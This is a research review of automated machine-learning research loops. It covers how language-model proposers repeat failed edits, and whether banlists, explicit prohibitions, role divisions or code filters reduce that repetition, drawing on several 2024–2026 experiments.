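| Part of the run | Experiments | Edits kept | Accuracy at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic architecture | 6 | 4 | 69.67% to 92.52% |
| Training settings and layout | 7 | 5 | 92.52% to 94.11% |
| Plateau | 29 | 6 | 94.11% to 95.10% |
| After the tools were widened | 21 | 8 | 95.10% to 96.59% |

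The first experiment produced 79.5% of the total gain by adding a feedforward layer to each attention block. The starting model lacked this standard part of a transformer, so the agent's most useful edit was also a very familiar one.

On the plateau, the agent mostly adjusted settings. It kept one edit for a gain of 0.01 percentage points, which is one image of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. It also retried two failed ideas. Experiment 36 used the same allocation of layers as experiment 19, and experiment 38 divided up the image the same way as experiment 18. Both repeats also failed, though they may have been reasonable because the rest of the recipe had changed in the meantime.

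Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers and code repositories. Before this, two of its 42 experiments had changed code and the rest only settings. Afterwards, 16 of 21 changed code. The average experiment gained about twice as much as on the plateau, mainly because the agent kept a larger share of its edits. The average gain from a kept edit hardly changed, at 0.19 points compared with 0.17.

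Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the cautious search more to the workflow than to the model. The same model made different proposals once it had more tools, and the loop gave it no way to develop two designs in parallel or return to an earlier one. They attribute a smaller part to the model because, after a bold idea failed, the agent made only small changes for several turns, although its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It also kept returning to the same well-known papers. The caution after a failure could equally come from the prompt, since the failed idea was then a recent entry in the log.

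A single run cannot separate these explanations. When the tools changed, the instructions also changed to encourage new mechanisms and require each hypothesis to cite earlier work or be labelled an extrapolation. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the agent could edit code before then. It lists code editing among the original tools, and the agent did change code twice, but the discussion of limitations describes permission to edit code as new. If the early instructions discouraged code changes, the rarity of those changes is weak evidence about the model's preferences. Safdar and Saadeldin had no second run, other model or human researcher for comparison, and they present their account of what each cause contributed as a hypothesis.

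The last part of the run, on the much larger ImageNet dataset, also makes it harder to credit the new tools. The agent had all its tools and instructions to propose bold ideas, and every experiment changed the model's structure, but it kept only two of 18 edits. After keeping the second, it proposed five variations on the same component, and all five failed. It wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation. The wider tools had changed the type of edit, but the agent still stayed close to its latest success. The greedy rule still applied, so this behaviour could come from the rule, the model or both.

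Proposals can also narrow without a greedy rule, as the chains of rewrites in Gurkan and colleagues' experiments did.

### Training on the score

In *autoresearch*, the proposer's weights stay fixed, and only the prompt changes. A search can also adjust the weights with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce ideas like those that scored well. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the two approaches, using a system that automatically implements and runs research ideas written by language models. Evolutionary search with leading models beat the starting recipes by a wide margin. Reinforcement learning raised the average score, but the models converged on simple ideas, and the best score did not improve.

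*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. In one task, the reward was the accuracy that a model reached after training with the proposed idea. In the other, a pretraining task, the reward was one divided by the validation loss. Ideas whose code failed to run received zero reward. Here too, the average reward rose but the maximum did not.

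The zero reward for failed runs may help explain the shift towards simple ideas. Suppose a simple idea runs successfully 95% of the time and reaches 50% accuracy, while an ambitious idea runs 40% of the time and reaches 60%. Their average rewards are 0.475 and 0.24, so training makes the simple idea more probable. But only the best result of a search matters, and in eight attempts the ambitious idea has a 98% chance of running at least once.

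### What a banlist could change

A banlist can most directly counter the influence of the record, because it marks past failures as edits to avoid rather than a pattern to continue. The bandit experiments offer some support for this kind of summary, because the set-up in which the model explored well also included a summarised history. But that summary covered every option, including the successful ones, whereas a banlist covers only failures.

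A banlist may do less about the preferences that a model brings from training, because a model that can't use its first choice may move to an equally predictable second choice. In Parikh's census, 95% of the answers that named an inventor other than Edison named Tesla. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian, and three fruits made up 84%. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* also warns that a model that avoids its default answer may crowd into the next most obvious group of ideas.

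Schaeffer and colleagues tried something close to a ban, but without a list. They told models to think of the metaphor that most models would choose, and then to take a different approach. Under their most effective rewordings, including this one, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Unlike a fixed prompt, a banlist can grow during a run. If the proposer moves from the learning rate to the warm-up and fails there as well, the loop can add the warm-up to the list.

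A banlist doesn't change the keep-or-discard rule, and it can make the rule's mistakes last longer. If the loop rejects a good architecture after one badly tuned run and then bans it, the proposer may never try it with a better learning rate. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest changing the loop itself by keeping several designs in development and requiring a new mechanism every few experiments, but they have not tested either change.

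Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, and a banlist cannot undo that change. It shifts probability from the listed edits to whatever else the model might propose. If training has left the model with mostly simple ideas, the replacements are likely to be simple too.

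## A banlist in use: the specialist-agent experiments

Ning and colleagues combined a banlist with several other measures against repetition and ran their system on three tasks. On one task, they also ran three controls, which changed the number of agents, their roles or what they could read. The controls show how the range of proposals and the final score changed, but none tested the banlist separately.

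### The tasks and the roles

| Task | Score | Roles | Trials | Improvements | Start and best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | validation bits per byte (lower is better) | 10 | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 to 1.0722 |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE, a combined score on language tasks (higher is better) | 5 | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 to 0.2244 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | training time in seconds, with at least 96% accuracy | 5 | 97 | 4 | 26.36 to 25.15 |

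The largest gain came from a change to the program's structure. On NanoChat-D12, an agent found that some of the model's layers were using a slow version of the attention code and switched them to a faster one. Later trials used the saved time to train on more data, which produced most of the improvement.

All the controls used Parameter Golf, which began as a public competition. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, participants had ten minutes to train a language model, and the model and its code had to fit into 16 megabytes. More than 1,000 people took part, most of them with coding agents, and many submissions were small changes to existing top-scoring entries. Ning and colleagues started their search from a public record of 1.0810, so competitors had probably already made many of the obvious adjustments.

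The ten roles for this task were architecture, optimisation, quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits), regularisation, loss, evaluation, curriculum, tokeniser, test-time training and meta-search, which looked for neglected settings. Every role ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and tried to improve the same score. Each role's instructions set out what it covered and what it should leave to the others.

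Dividing the work among ten roles guarantees some variety, because each role received between 84 and 96 of the 900 trials in Parameter Golf. Ning and colleagues count 157 architecture trials among the 1,197 in the three main runs, as a cautious minimum for the number of proposals that changed more than numerical settings. Parameter Golf accounts for 95 of those 157, which is about one role's share of its trials, so its count reflects the division of work more than what the model would have proposed without assigned roles.

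Parameter Golf agents all edit the same file, so only their instructions keep them to their own subjects. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes a similar system for chemistry that enforces the division in code. Before each run, the program restores every file outside the agent's area from a clean copy.

### What an agent reads before it proposes

Agents work in separate sessions, each with a new prompt. A session normally ends after one trial, and the rules allow a second only if the first result points to a specific next edit. An agent may start from an earlier saved version of the program instead of the current best.

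The background files on the task, the rules that all agents share and the description of the agent's role stay the same in the prompt throughout a run. The rest of the prompt is drawn from the log at the start of each session and includes the current best, a leaderboard, a summary of earlier hypotheses and their outcomes, and the ten most recent trials. Agents can also search the log themselves, and often did. In the Parameter Golf run, 57.9% of the shell commands that Ning and colleagues could classify read files from the shared record.

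A banlist is useful here because ten recent trials are a small part of the record. The three main runs produced 45 improvements, 592 valid results that were no better than the current best, and 560 trials that crashed, broke a limit or failed in some other way. If the ten recent trials come equally from ten roles, only one belongs to the agent's own role. A role's older failures can easily drop out of the recent trials, but a banlist can keep them in the prompt.

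Ning and colleagues give no example of a banlist and do not say who or what writes it. Code may generate the list from the log, in which case it could grow during a run. This would fit their description of the list as appearing beside the lineage, which changes from session to session. Or the researchers may have written it themselves from earlier runs. This would fit the fact that they fixed their prompt templates before launch and call the anti-anchoring measures "prompt revisions". The sample prompt in their appendix has no banlist section, and their public archive omits the full prompts agents received in each session.

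It matters which of these is true, because a fixed list can only contain failures the researchers already knew about. It would not help with a new type of edit that an agent started repeating halfway through the run.

The instructions for the optimisation role suggest what a banlist entry might look like. Their examples of edits whose effect rarely exceeds the noise are raising one weight-decay setting from 0.095 to 0.110 and lowering a small constant in the Adam optimiser from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹. An agent may still try such a change if it crosses "a qualitative threshold".

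Each banlist covers one role, but the roles overlap. Both the optimisation and meta-search agents may adjust the learning rate, for example, so a failure on one agent's list may be missing from the other's. By contrast, *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system in which teams form around research directions during the run, and each team keeps a registry of dead ends that the other teams can read.

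### Other measures against repetition

After a crash, the next prompt includes the most specific line of the error message and the place in the training script where the error occurred. An agent told only that a trial crashed may submit a slightly different version with the same fault. The error message can show, for example, that two matrices had incompatible shapes.

A separate warning appears when the last five trials in a role have each changed the score by less than 0.0005. In Parameter Golf, a role can trigger this warning while still making progress. The 36 improvements in the full run lowered the score by 0.0088 in total, an average of about 0.00024 each, so five typical improvements in a row would trigger it.

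Ning and colleagues also limit how often the meta-search role changes the same setting. Before adjusting a setting, the agent must count how many of its role's recent trials have already changed it. If more than five have, the agent should choose another setting. The limit works only if the agent counts the trials and follows the instruction.

The role descriptions also discourage small numerical edits. They tell an architecture agent whose hypothesis amounts to "change one number" to assume the idea belongs to another role and look for a structural change instead. The instructions suggest passing such ideas to the optimisation or meta-search role, but they also tell optimisation agents to avoid changing single coefficients. This leaves most of the canonical edits to meta-search, which received about a tenth of the trials.

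Unlike a list of failures, these descriptions also suggest alternatives, such as a different type of learning-rate schedule or a new way of connecting layers. That could keep a model from moving to an equally predictable second choice.

### Four ways of organising the search

Ning and colleagues compared the first 200 trials of the main Parameter Golf run with three controls of 200 trials each. All four searches started from the same recipe. One control used ten agents with identical general instructions, and another used a single generalist. The third kept the ten roles but removed the lineage. Its agents could still see the current best program, its score and the background files, but the system hid the earlier trials and blocked attempts to read them with shell commands.

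| Run | Effective number of ideas | Largest cluster | Near-duplicates | Improvements | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten roles with lineage | 134.8 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 16 | 1.0731 |
| Ten roles without lineage | 121.7 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3 | 1.0774 |
| Ten identical agents | 41.1 | 12.0% | 1.5% | 10 | 1.0745 |
| One generalist | 61.9 | 17.5% | 10.1% | 14 | 1.0754 |

Most of the difference in the range of ideas came from the roles. Replacing the specialists with identical agents reduced the effective number of ideas by about 70%, while removing the lineage reduced it by 10%. Removing the lineage hurt the score more, however. The run without it finished 0.0043 behind the main run, while the run with identical agents finished 0.0014 behind.

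Ten identical agents produced a narrower range of ideas than one generalist. In their run, 135 of the 200 trials fell into clusters that several agents shared, compared with 19 of 200 in the main run. Their near-duplicate rate was still the lowest of the four, so they returned to the same themes without proposing nearly identical edits.

Working in parallel may have contributed to this overlap, because several agents could start on the same idea before any of them had a result to add to the log. The identical agents completed 16.8 trials an hour and the generalist 2.3. The generalist took about 88 hours to complete 200 trials, while the ten roles took about 11, so a comparison over equal time would have favoured the teams much more strongly.

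Part of the roles' advantage may come from the way Ning and colleagues group proposals. They compare the words in each hypothesis, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. A hypothesis joins the closest existing cluster if the cosine similarity is at least 0.30, and otherwise starts a new one. Agents working on tokenisers and on quantisation use different words, so their proposals will rarely share a cluster.

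The roles may also have widened the search without making any one agent more inventive. With 20 trials per role and little overlap between roles, an effective number of 134.8 corresponds to about 13 ideas per role. Twenty trials drawn at random from the identical agents' run would probably contain a similar number. The gain came largely from the ten roles producing ideas on different subjects.

### The generalist that kept crashing

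The generalist spent 35 of its 200 trials on one cluster of ideas involving the "polar" coefficients, which are probably constants in an approximation that the Muon optimiser uses to calculate its updates. Of those 35 trials, 32 crashed. The largest cluster in the main run had only seven trials.

These crashes happened in the checks before training, so they used no GPU time, but each counted towards the limit of 200 trials. They also explain part of the generalist's low diversity. The 165 proposals outside that cluster have an effective number of ideas of about 85, compared with 61.9 for the whole run.

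A banlist should prevent this kind of repetition. After the first few crashes, a single entry could have marked the polar coefficients as off limits to the generalist. Ning and colleagues describe banlists only for specialist roles, and they do not report whether the generalist had one or which error messages it saw. The usual crash report includes a line from the training script, but these trials failed before the script ran.

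The generalist found 14 improvements, two fewer than the main run. The identical agents found ten but finished with a better score than the generalist. The number of improvements is a poor guide to the final score here, because one large gain can be worth more than several small ones.

### What the lineage contributed

Without lineage, the agents found their last improvement at trial 75 and then ran 125 more trials without success. Two of the ten roles found an improvement, compared with eight in the main run. The agents without lineage built on only three different versions of the program, compared with 15 for those with it. Sharing results across roles also seems to have helped. Twelve of the main run's improvements built on a recorded earlier trial in the same 200, and in ten cases that trial came from another role.

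Much of the difference involved a time limit. Each trained model's evaluation had to finish within 600 seconds, and the current best already took nearly that long. Without lineage, 61.5% of trials exceeded the limit, compared with 19.0% in the main run. Ning and colleagues attribute this to the missing list of recent trials, which was the only part of the prompt that showed how little time was left.

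That explanation is incomplete, because the identical agents had the lineage and still exceeded the limit in 59.0% of trials. Having both roles and lineage seems to have mattered. An agent whose role covers only the learning-rate schedule, for example, has less opportunity to slow down the evaluation. A control with identical agents and no lineage would help separate the two effects, but Ning and colleagues did not run one.

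The time limit also affects how much credit the wider range of ideas deserves, because among trials that did not exceed it, the narrower set of proposals succeeded about as often. The identical agents improved the score in ten of about 82 such trials (12%), and the main run did so in 16 of about 162 (10%). The comparison slightly favours the identical agents, since improvements become harder to find as the score falls and the main run had progressed further.

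### How much credit the banlist can take

The run without lineage may also have removed the banlist. Ning and colleagues list the sections they took out of the prompt, including the leaderboard, the recent trials and the warning about small changes, but they do not mention the banlist. It must have disappeared too if code generated it from the log, but the agents could still read it if it was part of the fixed instructions.

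If the banlist was removed from the prompt, the result suggests that it added little variety beyond what the roles already provided. The near-duplicate rate stayed at 2.0%, and the effective number of ideas fell by only a tenth, even though the agents had also lost the rest of the record. If the banlist stayed in the prompt, the comparison can't be used to judge its effect.

An older pair of runs, each with 91 trials, seems more favourable to the anti-anchoring measures. A generalist that predated the measures had an effective number of 39.3 ideas and a near-duplicate rate of 10.0%. A team of specialists reached 74.1 ideas with no near-duplicates, and found seven improvements, compared with three for the generalist. But the two runs also differed in their roles, the number of agents working at once and the version of the surrounding software, so Ning and colleagues do not use this pair as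 their main comparison.

The later generalist's results do not show that the revised prompts solved the problem. Its near-duplicate rate was 10.1%, almost the same as before, and its largest cluster held 17.5% of trials, up from 7.7%. The later run was more than twice as long and so had more earlier proposals to repeat, which may have masked some benefit from the revisions. The revisions also may not have applied to a generalist.

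The results may also reflect chance, because each of the four ways of organising the search had only one run. The competition had a stricter standard for new records. According to Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a page of answers about the rules, a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough repeated runs to show the improvement at p < 0.01. If the 0.005 nats is per token, and a token covers three or four bytes of text, the margin is about 0.002 bits per byte.

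The main run's lead over the identical agents, 0.0014, is below that threshold. Its lead over the generalist, 0.0022, is about equal to the threshold. Its lead over the run without lineage is roughly twice as large. The search accepts any reduction in the score, however small, and trains each Parameter Golf candidate only once. In the last 700 trials of the full run, 20 accepted improvements lowered the score by an average of 0.00005 each, and some of them may have been noise.

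The gap in the effective number of ideas between 134.8 and 121.7 could easily be random, and it is the only gap that might include an effect of the banlist. The gap between the agents with roles (134.8) and the identical agents (41.1) is much harder to attribute to chance.

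## Whether models avoid what they are told has failed

A banlist works only if the model follows it. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues used their catalogue of 40 named edits to test whether models do.

The search improved a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, at operating a phone from screenshots. This agent had to tap the right part of the screen or answer a question about it. Each edit changed the agent's instructions, the appearance of the screenshots or the maximum length of its replies. One edit added an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and another converted the screenshots to greyscale.

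In each of 30 iterations, the proposer received the catalogue, the edits already in use, their accuracy and the history of earlier trials, then proposed one more edit. The loop kept the edit if accuracy on 60 test items rose by more than 0.02, which required at least two more correct answers. Each history entry listed the edit, the new accuracy, whether the loop had kept the edit, and two items the agent had got wrong. The software stored the agent's answers, so the same combination of edits always got the same score, and repeating a trial could not reveal noise.

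Three open models acted as proposers: Gemma-4-26B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each ran 12 loops. Half the loops showed the full history, and the others only the last eight trials. Chen and colleagues also wrote a second version of the catalogue, with different names and descriptions for the same edits, to check whether the results depended on presentation.

### A static test and a real search

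Before running the loops, Chen and colleagues gave each model a prepared prompt showing the unedited agent and a history of 8 or 16 rejected edits. The history included the model's own first choice, and the other edits were drawn at random. Gemma and Qwen never chose a rejected edit in 60 trials each, and Mistral did so in 5 of 60.

The same models chose rejected edits much more often in their own searches. In valid steps where the history showed at least one rejected edit, Qwen chose one of these edits 19% of the time, Gemma 20% and Mistral 66%. Averaged with equal weight for each combination of model and catalogue, the rate was 32 percentage points higher than in the static test (95% confidence interval 27 to 37).

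These rates exclude repeats whose first trial had dropped out of the eight-trial view. The earlier figure of 28% to 63% of valid iterations includes them. When the loop showed the full history instead of the short view, the number of iterations lost to repeats fell from 65 to 38 for Gemma and from 58 to 40 for Qwen. It changed little for Mistral, from 110 to 116.

### Comparison with a random choice

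A raw rate is hard to interpret because the number of rejected edits changes during a run. If most of the catalogue has failed, even a random choice will often repeat a failure. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the proposer with a uniform choice, in which every available edit is equally likely:

α = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(u / (1 − u))

Here p is the probability that the proposer picks a rejected edit, and u is the share of the available edits that the loop has rejected. α is 0 if the proposer picks rejected edits as often as a uniform choice would, and positive if it picks them more often.

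Suppose 8 of 40 available edits have failed and the proposer picks a failed one 35% of the time. A uniform choice would do so 20% of the time. The odds are 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54 for the proposer and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the uniform choice. Their ratio is about 2.15, so α ≈ ln 2.15 ≈ 0.77.

In the loops, α was +0.35 for Gemma and −0.03 for Qwen, so these models picked rejected edits about as often as a random choice would. Mistral's α was +3.11, so its odds of picking a rejected edit were about 22 times those of a random choice.

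### Why a model's own failures are harder to avoid

In a loop, an edit can fail only if the model has proposed it, so the rejected edits are ones the model tends to propose. But in the static test, the model was unlikely to propose most of the rejected edits anyway.

To measure this self-selection, Chen and colleagues took prompts from the loops, removed the whole history and asked the models again. For the edits that the loop had rejected, α was +2.72 for Gemma, +2.11 for Qwen and +1.28 for Mistral. The models had a similar preference for edits they had chosen earlier with other versions of the agent. They therefore seem to have already favoured the rejected edits, rather than finding them more attractive because they had failed. The comparison with earlier choices is less certain because it used 24 to 26 prompts per model and was not planned in advance.

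Compared with no history, including the history lowered the re-proposal rate by 0.57 for Gemma and 0.36 for Qwen, but raised it by 0.31 for Mistral. Gemma's and Qwen's near-random rates in the loops thus reflect both a strong preference for certain edits and partial avoidance of them.

A model can pass the static test by moving to its second choice, because the prompt rules out only its first. During a search, the second and third choices often fail as well. α was about −0.4 for both Gemma and Qwen while the edits they had chosen most often in the static test were still available. Once those edits had been rejected, α was +0.61 for Gemma and +0.39 for Qwen, although the intervals are wide.

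There is little sign that the models deliberately retried failed edits. In an earlier exploratory study with the same catalogue, models re-proposed near misses somewhat more often than clear failures overall, but not consistently within individual runs. Two language models coded the proposers' explanations for 30 re-proposals, and one found only two explicit retries while the other found three. More often, the proposer cited an item that the agent had got wrong and presented the edit as a remedy. But when Chen and colleagues moved those items to other entries in the history, the proposers' choices did not shift to match, so the explanations may not describe what influenced the choices.

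### Stating that an edit has failed

The wording experiment used 120 new prompts from the loops, with three replies to each. In each condition, Chen and colleagues added one sentence just before the final question.

| Added sentence | Re-proposal rate |
|---|---|
| none | 0.30 |
| a list of the edits' names, with no comment | about 0.25 |
| the same names, with a statement that these edits were already in use or had been tried with the current version and rejected | 0.09 |
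| the same statement, followed by "Do not propose any of them." | 0.03 |

Compared with the neutral list, the statement of rejection lowered the rate by 0.16 (interval 0.09 to 0.22), and the rate fell for every model. Repeating the names close to the question therefore does not fully explain the drop. The statement added little new information, since the history already marked each trial as kept or not kept.

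The evidence that adding a prohibition helps is weaker. The rate fell by another 0.05, but the p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Nearly all of the reduction came from Mistral, whose rate fell by 0.15. Gemma and Qwen had few re-proposals left to prevent. After the statement of rejection alone, both chose rejected edits less often than chance, while Mistral still chose them more often than chance.

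Shortening the history also helped. When Chen and colleagues deleted the examples of items the agent had got wrong, the rate fell by 0.17. Mistral's rate returned almost to its original level when they replaced the examples with irrelevant text of similar length, so for that model the amount of text seems to have mattered more than its content. Qwen's rate stayed low with the irrelevant text, and Gemma's hardly changed in either case.

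### Reasoning models and the limits of the experiment

The three main proposers had been asked for at most two sentences of reasoning. To see whether longer reasoning helps, Chen and colleagues compared two versions of another open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 40 prompts. The version trained to reason at length re-proposed a rejected edit on 2 prompts, and the standard version did so on 18. Both had a limit of 4,000 tokens. When the same provider ran both versions, with three replies per prompt, the rates were 6% and 38%.

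Longer reasoning may not explain the whole gap, since the two versions also differ in their training. But in the earlier study, another reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, re-proposed rejected edits in only 16 of 327 steps. The strongest current models may therefore repeat themselves less than the three main proposers, but the experiment included no proprietary models.

All the loops worked on one artificial task with the same set of 40 edits, and none of the proposers wrote its own code. The wording experiment tested single replies to prompts taken from earlier loops, so it does not show whether the added sentence would keep working over a whole search or lead to a better score.

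### When a failure record makes a repeat more likely

In much smaller models, a record of failure can have the opposite of its intended effect. *Feedback That Backfires*, by Esmail Gumaan, tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In simulated office tasks, the models wrote calls to software tools, such as one that looks up a contact. Gumaan took correct calls, introduced typical mistakes, and measured how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after the transcript recorded its failure. The measure is the "corrective gain":

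G = ln π(a | C) − ln π(a | C′)

Here π is the model's probability of writing the call a. C is the context before the attempt, and C′ is the same context with the failed call and its error message added. A positive G would mean that the record discouraged a repeat. G was negative for all six models, averaging −17.4 nats for a whole call. That is about −1 nat per token, which means the record multiplied the odds of each token by 2.8. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

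Most of this effect came from having the text of the call in the prompt. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call, 83% of the effect remained. Language models tend to copy text from their context, and in these small models that tendency had a much larger effect than the information that the call had failed.

Telling the model not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by 0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. A note that gave only the number of the failed attempt worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the text of the call.

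In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 tasks on its own, with up to six steps for each.

| What the model saw after a failed call | Share of failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| the call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| the same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| nothing, because the system deleted the attempt | 80% | 33% |

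The instruction's effect on repeats could easily be due to chance. It raised the number of solved tasks, but Gumaan could not identify why. The description roughly halved the share of repeats, although this could also be due to chance, and it did not help the model solve more tasks. Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition. The model always chose the most probable next token, so when it saw the same prompt again, it wrote the same call.

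### How the two results may fit together

The two studies seem to disagree about whether telling a model not to repeat a failure helps. Model size may explain part of the difference, because the proposers in the catalogue experiment had at least 14 times as many parameters as the largest model in *Feedback That Backfires*. Within each model family Gumaan tested, the larger models were also less affected by the failure record.

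The instructions also differed. Gumaan gave a general rule in the system prompt, while the wording experiment named each rejected edit just before the question. A general rule also had little effect in Chen and colleagues' earlier study, where telling the proposers not to propose rejected edits again lowered the rate only from 0.33 to 0.29.

Copying may also matter less with a catalogue. In Gumaan's experiment, the record added a long, exact piece of text that was new to the prompt. In the catalogue experiment, the prompt already named every edit, so repeating a rejected edit's name gave it less of an advantage. Neither study varied the size of the model, the type of instruction and the form of the record together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

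Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because much larger models also repeat failed calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash often made the same call again after a failure or an empty result. When it planned one step at a time, it repeated at least one call exactly in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. When it planned further ahead, the figures were 1.9% and 5.9%.

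### Other evidence on prohibitions

Telling a model to avoid a subject also puts that subject in its prompt. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, tested whether models that are now old obeyed such instructions in conversations that tended to lead to the forbidden topic. The instruction raised the share of replies that mentioned the topic from 33% to 36% for OpenHermes-7B, but lowered it from 33% to 13% for GPT-4, the most capable model tested. After training on pairs of replies, one with the topic and one without, OpenHermes-7B mentioned the topic in 17% of its replies when told to avoid it.

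*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) explains such failures as cases where the model's tendency to give a natural answer is stronger than the effect of the prohibition. Sometimes the prohibition makes the forbidden word more likely. On this account, the edits a model is most inclined to propose would be the hardest to ban, which fits the results from the catalogue experiment. The position of the ban may matter too. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that a forbidden concept became more prominent immediately after the instruction to avoid it, and that the effect grew when longer or more meaningful text followed.

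Models can also become less likely to obey a prohibition as a conversation gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models read a file of formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging session. At turn 5, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials. By turn 25 it obeyed the ban in 20%, although it still included a required incident number every time.

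This decline was mostly limited to one rule. Of the four models with detailed records, Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in this version of the experiment. Compliance with the other four prohibitions stayed at 87% or higher for all four models, except that Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks fell to 53%. One possible reason for the decline is that a bullet point in an early reply becomes an example for later ones, but Gamage could not separate this effect from that of the growing distance between the rules and the reply. In an automated search, the risk would be greatest for an agent that reads its banlist once and then continues in the same conversation for hours. A loop that builds a new prompt for each proposal can put the list close to the question every time.

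Models can also break rules that they remember. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, asked seven models to develop research proposals under five to eight fixed constraints. Over six turns, scripted messages pressed them to make the proposals more novel or add components. The models could restate the constraints almost without error, but many of their final proposals did not fully satisfy them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share that did not ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share was higher for every model. Asking an agent to repeat its banlist is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow the list.

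Most of the breaches that Opus found were minor. Models broke 2.5% of prohibitions, the lowest rate for any type of constraint, compared with 19.8% of resource limits. This seems to conflict with the rapid decline that Gamage measured, but a ban on bullet points applies to every line of a long reply, while avoiding a particular method is usually one decision. Avoiding a failed edit is more like avoiding a method.

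### Denial prompting

Denial prompting uses bans to push a model towards less familiar solutions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, applied it to 199 easy programming problems. GPT-4 solved a problem and then, in a second request, listed the techniques in the solution, such as a loop or a hash map. The procedure then banned one of them at random and asked for a new solution, up to five times. Unlike a banlist of failures, denial prompting bans a technique the model has just used, whether or not it worked.

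Lu and colleagues then gave models the problems together with the accumulated bans. The results for GPT-4 were as follows.

| Banned techniques | Solutions that obeyed every ban | Solutions that passed the tests | Share of techniques absent from a sample of human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.1% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 75.4% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 7.1% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 5.2% | 12.4% |
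| 4 | 26.1% | 2.3% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

The bans made the solutions more unusual, with most of the increase coming from the first ban, but they also made the solutions worse. The share of solutions that both passed the tests and obeyed the bans fell from 8.1% with one ban to zero with four or five.

Some of the decline in obedience is expected, because a longer list gives the model more chances to break a ban. If GPT-4 had obeyed each ban 75.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would have obeyed all five in about 24% of cases. It actually did so in 14.4%, so longer lists were harder to follow than this calculation suggests. The later bans may also have been harder to obey, because the earlier ones had already ruled out some of the simplest techniques. Only 97 of the problems had five bans, so the last row covers a different set of problems from the first.

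These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of following a banlist in an automated search. A program needs several techniques at once, any of which can break a ban, while a proposer usually suggests one change at a time and has many others to choose from. GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

### Wording and length of a banlist

The two studies most clearly support log entries that name each failed edit and state that the loop tried it with the current version and rejected it. A general rule against repeating failures had little effect on repetition in either study. An explicit prohibition adds only a few words and may help with a model like Mistral. In the hypothetical log at the start of the report, the entry on learning rates above 0.05 could also state that all three trials used the current script and that the loop rejected them. The loop would have to revise the entry whenever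 it accepted a new edit, because those trials would no longer have used the current script.

A short description of a failed edit is probably safer than its code. The evidence comes mainly from very small models, which tend to copy the text of a failure. But the larger proposers in the catalogue experiment also repeated themselves less, on average, when the history left out details of the agent's mistakes.

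None of these experiments varied the length of a banlist during a search. In the loops run by Chen and colleagues, the history contained an average of about five rejected edits in the short view and between six and seven in the full view, so the results on wording apply to lists of roughly that size. Longer lists are not necessarily a problem, since Gemma and Qwen also avoided every failed edit in static histories of up to 16 failures, though the models had little reason to choose most of those edits.

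This suggests choosing banlist entries by how often the model proposes them again. The three edits that each model had chosen most often in the static test accounted for 43% of Gemma's re-proposals in the loops, 47% of Qwen's and 68% of Mistral's, so a list of just three entries could prevent many repeats. Entries should also stay on the list after the corresponding trials drop out of the recent history, because Gemma and Qwen wasted more iterations when they could see only the last eight trials.

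Developers testing a banlist should count repeats in a real search, because a test on a prepared prompt with randomly chosen failures can greatly overstate how well a model follows the list. Even the most effective wording left a re-proposal rate of 0.03, so a search that must avoid all repeats also needs a filter in its code.

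## Filters that enforce a ban in code

A filter compares each new edit with a list of blocked edits and discards any match before the loop runs it. The proposer then suggests something else, and only an edit that passes the filter uses up a trial. The ban no longer depends on the proposer obeying an instruction, but the code needs a rule for deciding when two edits are the same.

### What a perfect filter could gain

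Suppose a proposer chooses among 33 edits. It picks its favourite with probability 0.4, the next two with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and each of the other thirty with probability 0.01. In n independent draws, the expected number of different edits is

E = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

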